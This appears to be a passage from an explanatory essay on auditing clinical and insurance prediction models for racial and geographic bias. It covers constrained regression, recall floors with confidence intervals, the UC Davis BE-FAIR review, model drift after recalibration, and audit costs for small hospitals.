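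They first set a target for each minority group by estimating how much its members would have spent if they had used care like white people of the same age group, sex, number of diagnosed conditions, disability history and county. This added $518 a year for each Black person, $513 for each Hispanic person, $604 for each Asian or Pacific Islander person and $300 for each American Indian or Alaska Native person.

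They then compared two ways to meet the targets without raising total spending. Constrained regression chooses the payment for each diagnosis and other characteristic so as to:

minimise the sum of (actual spending − predicted spending)²

subject to two conditions:

- average predicted spending − average actual spending = the target, in each minority group
- total predicted spending = total actual spending

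Post-processing keeps the original formula and adds the extra amount to the payment for every member of the minority groups. To balance the budget, it takes the same amount, about $68, from the payment for every white member.

Constrained regression and post-processing affect different people. Constrained regression raised payments for health conditions that were more common in the minority groups, so plans would also receive more for white patients with those conditions. It generally directed more money than post-processing did to people in counties with worse social and economic conditions, whatever their race. It also needs data on race only during training, whereas post-processing needs the data for every payment.

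Neither method noticeably worsened the predictions. The original formula explained 12.7% of the variation in spending, and the new ones explained 12.6% or 12.7%. The average error rose by at most $21, from $8,359. These small differences are unsurprising, because individual spending varies so widely (the standard deviation was $18,581) that moving payments by a few hundred dollars barely affects the fit. In triage, however, a small change in score can decide whether someone near the cut-off gets help.

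A plan might also keep the extra money without improving anyone's care. Reitsma and colleagues did not study how insurers would respond, and they say other policies would have to accompany the new formula.

Evidence from clinical models is mixed. The review *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* describes work by Pfohl and colleagues on heart-disease risk in more than 250,000 patients. They trained a model to give patients with the same outcome similar scores across groups. Among people who developed the disease, the distance between men's and women's scores fell by about two-thirds. Differences by age also shrank, but differences by race hardly changed. Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022) reports that fairness techniques could worsen predictions of hospital deaths, long stays and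 readmissions.

Nor can a constraint on recall correct for a label that omits the same people as the tool.

### What UC Davis changed

Gupta and colleagues reviewed the UC Davis score with a nine-step method they call BE-FAIR. The steps run from planning with people who know the affected communities to monitoring the model in use. The table shows their results for unplanned hospital stays at the cut-off of 60.

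| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian American or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an unplanned stay | 4.4% | 8.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Recall | 39.2% | 51.1% | 35.1% | 30.0% |
| Selected patients who had a stay | 20.1% | 33.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% |

Black and Hispanic patients went on to have more hospital stays than white patients with the same score, so the score understated their relative risk. Recall was still highest for Black patients because so many of them had high scores. Hispanic patients did badly on both measures. They had more hospital stays than white patients, but the figures imply that the tool selected only about 6.8% of them, compared with 8.6% of white patients.

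The team kept the cut-off. Gupta and colleagues say it suited the outreach staff's capacity and reduced potential bias for some groups. UC Davis Health (2025), however, says in a news article that the team identified the ideal cut-off to reduce the underprediction. A cut-off can't reduce underprediction because it doesn't change the scores. A lower one would have reached more of the patients whose risk the score understated, but it would also have given the staff more people to contact.

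Most of the changes were to the work around the model. Staff received training in collecting data from patients with conditions that affect memory, and outreach teams began calling at different times of the month to reach people with competing demands. The team also wrote a standard way to tell patients that a model had helped select them. These are sensible responses to missing records and missed calls, but Gupta and colleagues don't compare results before and after, so it's unclear from the paper whether any gap narrowed. The analysis left out 21.6% of the records because a score, gender, race or address-based measure was missing. The researchers found no substantive differences between these records and the rest.

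### A recall floor with an interval

A hospital can replace a fixed limit on the gap with a minimum level of recall for every group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this a minimum rate constraint. *OxonFair* (2024) describes software that lets developers set one, and gives an example requiring at least 70% recall in every group. The software may reduce recall for a group that is already above the minimum if that improves overall accuracy, so a hospital should also report which groups of patients had lower recall as a result.

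The town has 950 places for 1,120 people in need, so it can't set a recall floor above 85% for everyone. A floor of 75% for each group and each district would take 840 places and leave 110 for clinicians to fill at their discretion. The original tool would fail this test because its recall is 62.5% in group B and 50% in South.

The town can measure recall independently of who received care by giving health checks to a random sample of patients. Checking 500 people in group B would find about 80 in need, of whom the tool would have selected about 50. Measured recall would be 62.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 72%. The tool would fail because the whole interval is below 75%.

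With only 200 checks, the interval would include 75%, so the town would need to check more people before reaching a verdict. This rule guards against alarms and passes that are due to chance.

### Justifying each location term and naming who decides

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations from a project called STANDING Together, asks users of health data to report how they used relevant patient attributes, including as a feature, proxy or label. Others can then examine the scientific basis for each use. A hospital could keep a similar record for every location term:

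- the data source, its release date and the size of the areas
- the reason why place changes a patient's risk or benefit
- the results for each group with and without the term
- the patients who bear the errors
- the date when the justification expires

The developer could justify the district term in the town's tool only by saying that it improves spending predictions. That is not a medical reason, so the developer should remove the term. A doctor could justify the fever rule by citing the prevalence in each district and the date it was last measured.

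One named person should have to sign the decision to keep, change or stop a tool in response to monitoring results, and should have enough authority over the budget to pay for any change. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) assigns specific decisions to specific leadership roles and offers criteria for keeping race or ancestry in a model. A committee, such as the one the UC Davis team reported its monitoring to, can still bring in different kinds of expertise.

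*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that institutions define acceptable disparities in advance, investigate their causes, and suspend or restrict a tool if the harm exceeds the limit. But if the town switched off its tool without replacing it, 950 people would lose help and nobody in South would gain any. A suspension plan should therefore specify a fallback, such as nurse referrals or a lottery among eligible patients.

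### What goes stale

A tool that passes this check can fail it later. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed three models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery without using race. The models were trained on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals and tested every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The study covered 1.74 million operations in total.

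The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for everyone, but it fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. The researchers recalibrated the model whenever its overall calibration worsened. This improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap between them.

Recalibration had other side effects. The original pneumonia model's calibration became more similar for men and women, but only because it got worse for men. Updating the model improved calibration more for men, which reopened the gap. In the readmission model, updating restored accuracy but lowered recall below its starting level. A hospital that sets a minimum recall should therefore repeat the whole check after every update.

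Davis and colleagues could only compare Black patients with white patients and women with men, because other groups were too small, and they didn't test location. But the study covers enough time and patients to show that an audit at launch is not sufficient.

Four kinds of change matter most for a tool that uses location, and they leave different signs.

| What changes | What monitoring shows |
|---|---|
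| The population | Rates of need shift, and recall or calibration changes gradually in some groups |
| The deprivation index | Many scores change on the day of a new release, in particular areas, although patients' health records haven't changed |
| Clinical practice | A test, diagnosis code or treatment becomes more or less common, often at one hospital first |
| Data shaped by earlier selections | Patients who were in the programme and similar patients who weren't drift apart in the records |

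Sudden changes are easier to notice than gradual ones. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43%, and staff temporarily switched it off. A new release of the index can cause an equally abrupt change, so the hospital should rank its patients with both versions before adopting the new one.

For gradual changes, *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends recalibration, for example by Platt scaling, which fits a new curve to convert scores into probabilities. That helps if doctors act on the probability. But if the hospital gives its places to the 950 patients with the highest scores, applying one new curve to everyone doesn't change the ranking, so the hospital selects the same patients.

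Running the tool more often doesn't solve this either. UCLA Health now runs its care-management model monthly instead of quarterly, according to UC Tech News' *The Population Risk Model Redesign Project Team*. More frequent runs use newer patient data, but the patterns the model learned in training may still be out of date.

Feedback from earlier selections is the hardest change to interpret. Suppose the town's programme cuts a moderately ill patient's chance of an emergency admission from 40% to 20%. If all these patients in North get help and none in South do, 20% are admitted in North and 40% in South. A model retrained on admissions would then give South's patients twice the risk score, and places would move there. After a year of help in South, the difference could reverse.

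If the label is recorded illness, feedback works in the other direction. Nurses find and record new diagnoses in the patients they visit, so North's patients look sicker every year while South's records stay sparse. The hospital can separate these effects from real changes in need by including past enrolment in its analysis and continuing to offer health checks to a random sample of people the tool didn't select.

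The hospital should repeat the check on a fixed date each year, and sooner if it changes the model, the index or the programme, if a clinic opens or closes, or if the number of patients selected in any district changes suddenly.

### Excusing every gap

A hospital that is allowed to explain its gaps may excuse all of them, because there is nearly always a plausible reason: the groups' needs differ, the sample is small, or the index has just changed. The person who signs the decision works for the hospital, and extra places in South cost money. A hospital could even make sure it never fails the recall floor by checking so few patients that the interval always includes 75%. A fixed limit is harder to evade because anyone can see whether the number is above or below it.

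A hospital can use a fixed limit to open an inquiry without letting it decide the outcome. If the selection-rate ratio is below 0.8, or measured recall is below the minimum, the hospital has to investigate by a set date. If it has no independent evidence for its explanation by then, it has to treat the tool as failing. A manager who allocated places by need and broke the four-fifths rule as a result could use the results of the health checks to close the inquiry.

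Because the original tool passes the four-fifths rule, the recall check has to run whatever the ratio is. Someone still has to judge the evidence, and a hospital could do that badly or dishonestly. Publishing the reasons and asking an outside reviewer to read them would make this harder but not impossible.

### The cost for small hospitals

Many hospitals do much less than this. In a lecture on machine learning in health care, Celi cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals, of which 65% used predictive AI. Of those that did, 61% had evaluated their models on local data and 44% had checked for bias. Four in five used models from their health-record vendor, and small rural hospitals tended to buy them off the shelf. Digital Health Insights reports on a white paper that describes a "capacity chasm," in which the clinics and hospitals that serve the most vulnerable patients are often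 the least able to evaluate AI.

Gupta and colleagues say a part-time statistical analyst is enough to evaluate a model, whether the health system built it or bought it. That is probably enough for the calculations, but the UC Davis team also met regularly for two years, and a rural hospital may have no analyst. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small systems and for safety-net systems, which serve many patients with little or no insurance.

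Hospitals that use the same vendor's tool could pool their results, which would give them larger groups to compare. But a pooled result can hide a failure at one hospital, so each would still need a small check of its own.

The town could run such a check with 200 health examinations and no data on race. In each district, staff would examine 100 people chosen at random from those the tool had not selected. They would expect to find about seven people in need in South and none in North. The chance of finding nobody in need in South would be about 1 in 2,000. The hospital would learn that the tool was missing people in South, but it would not get a precise estimate of recall or learn how much of the harm falls on group B.
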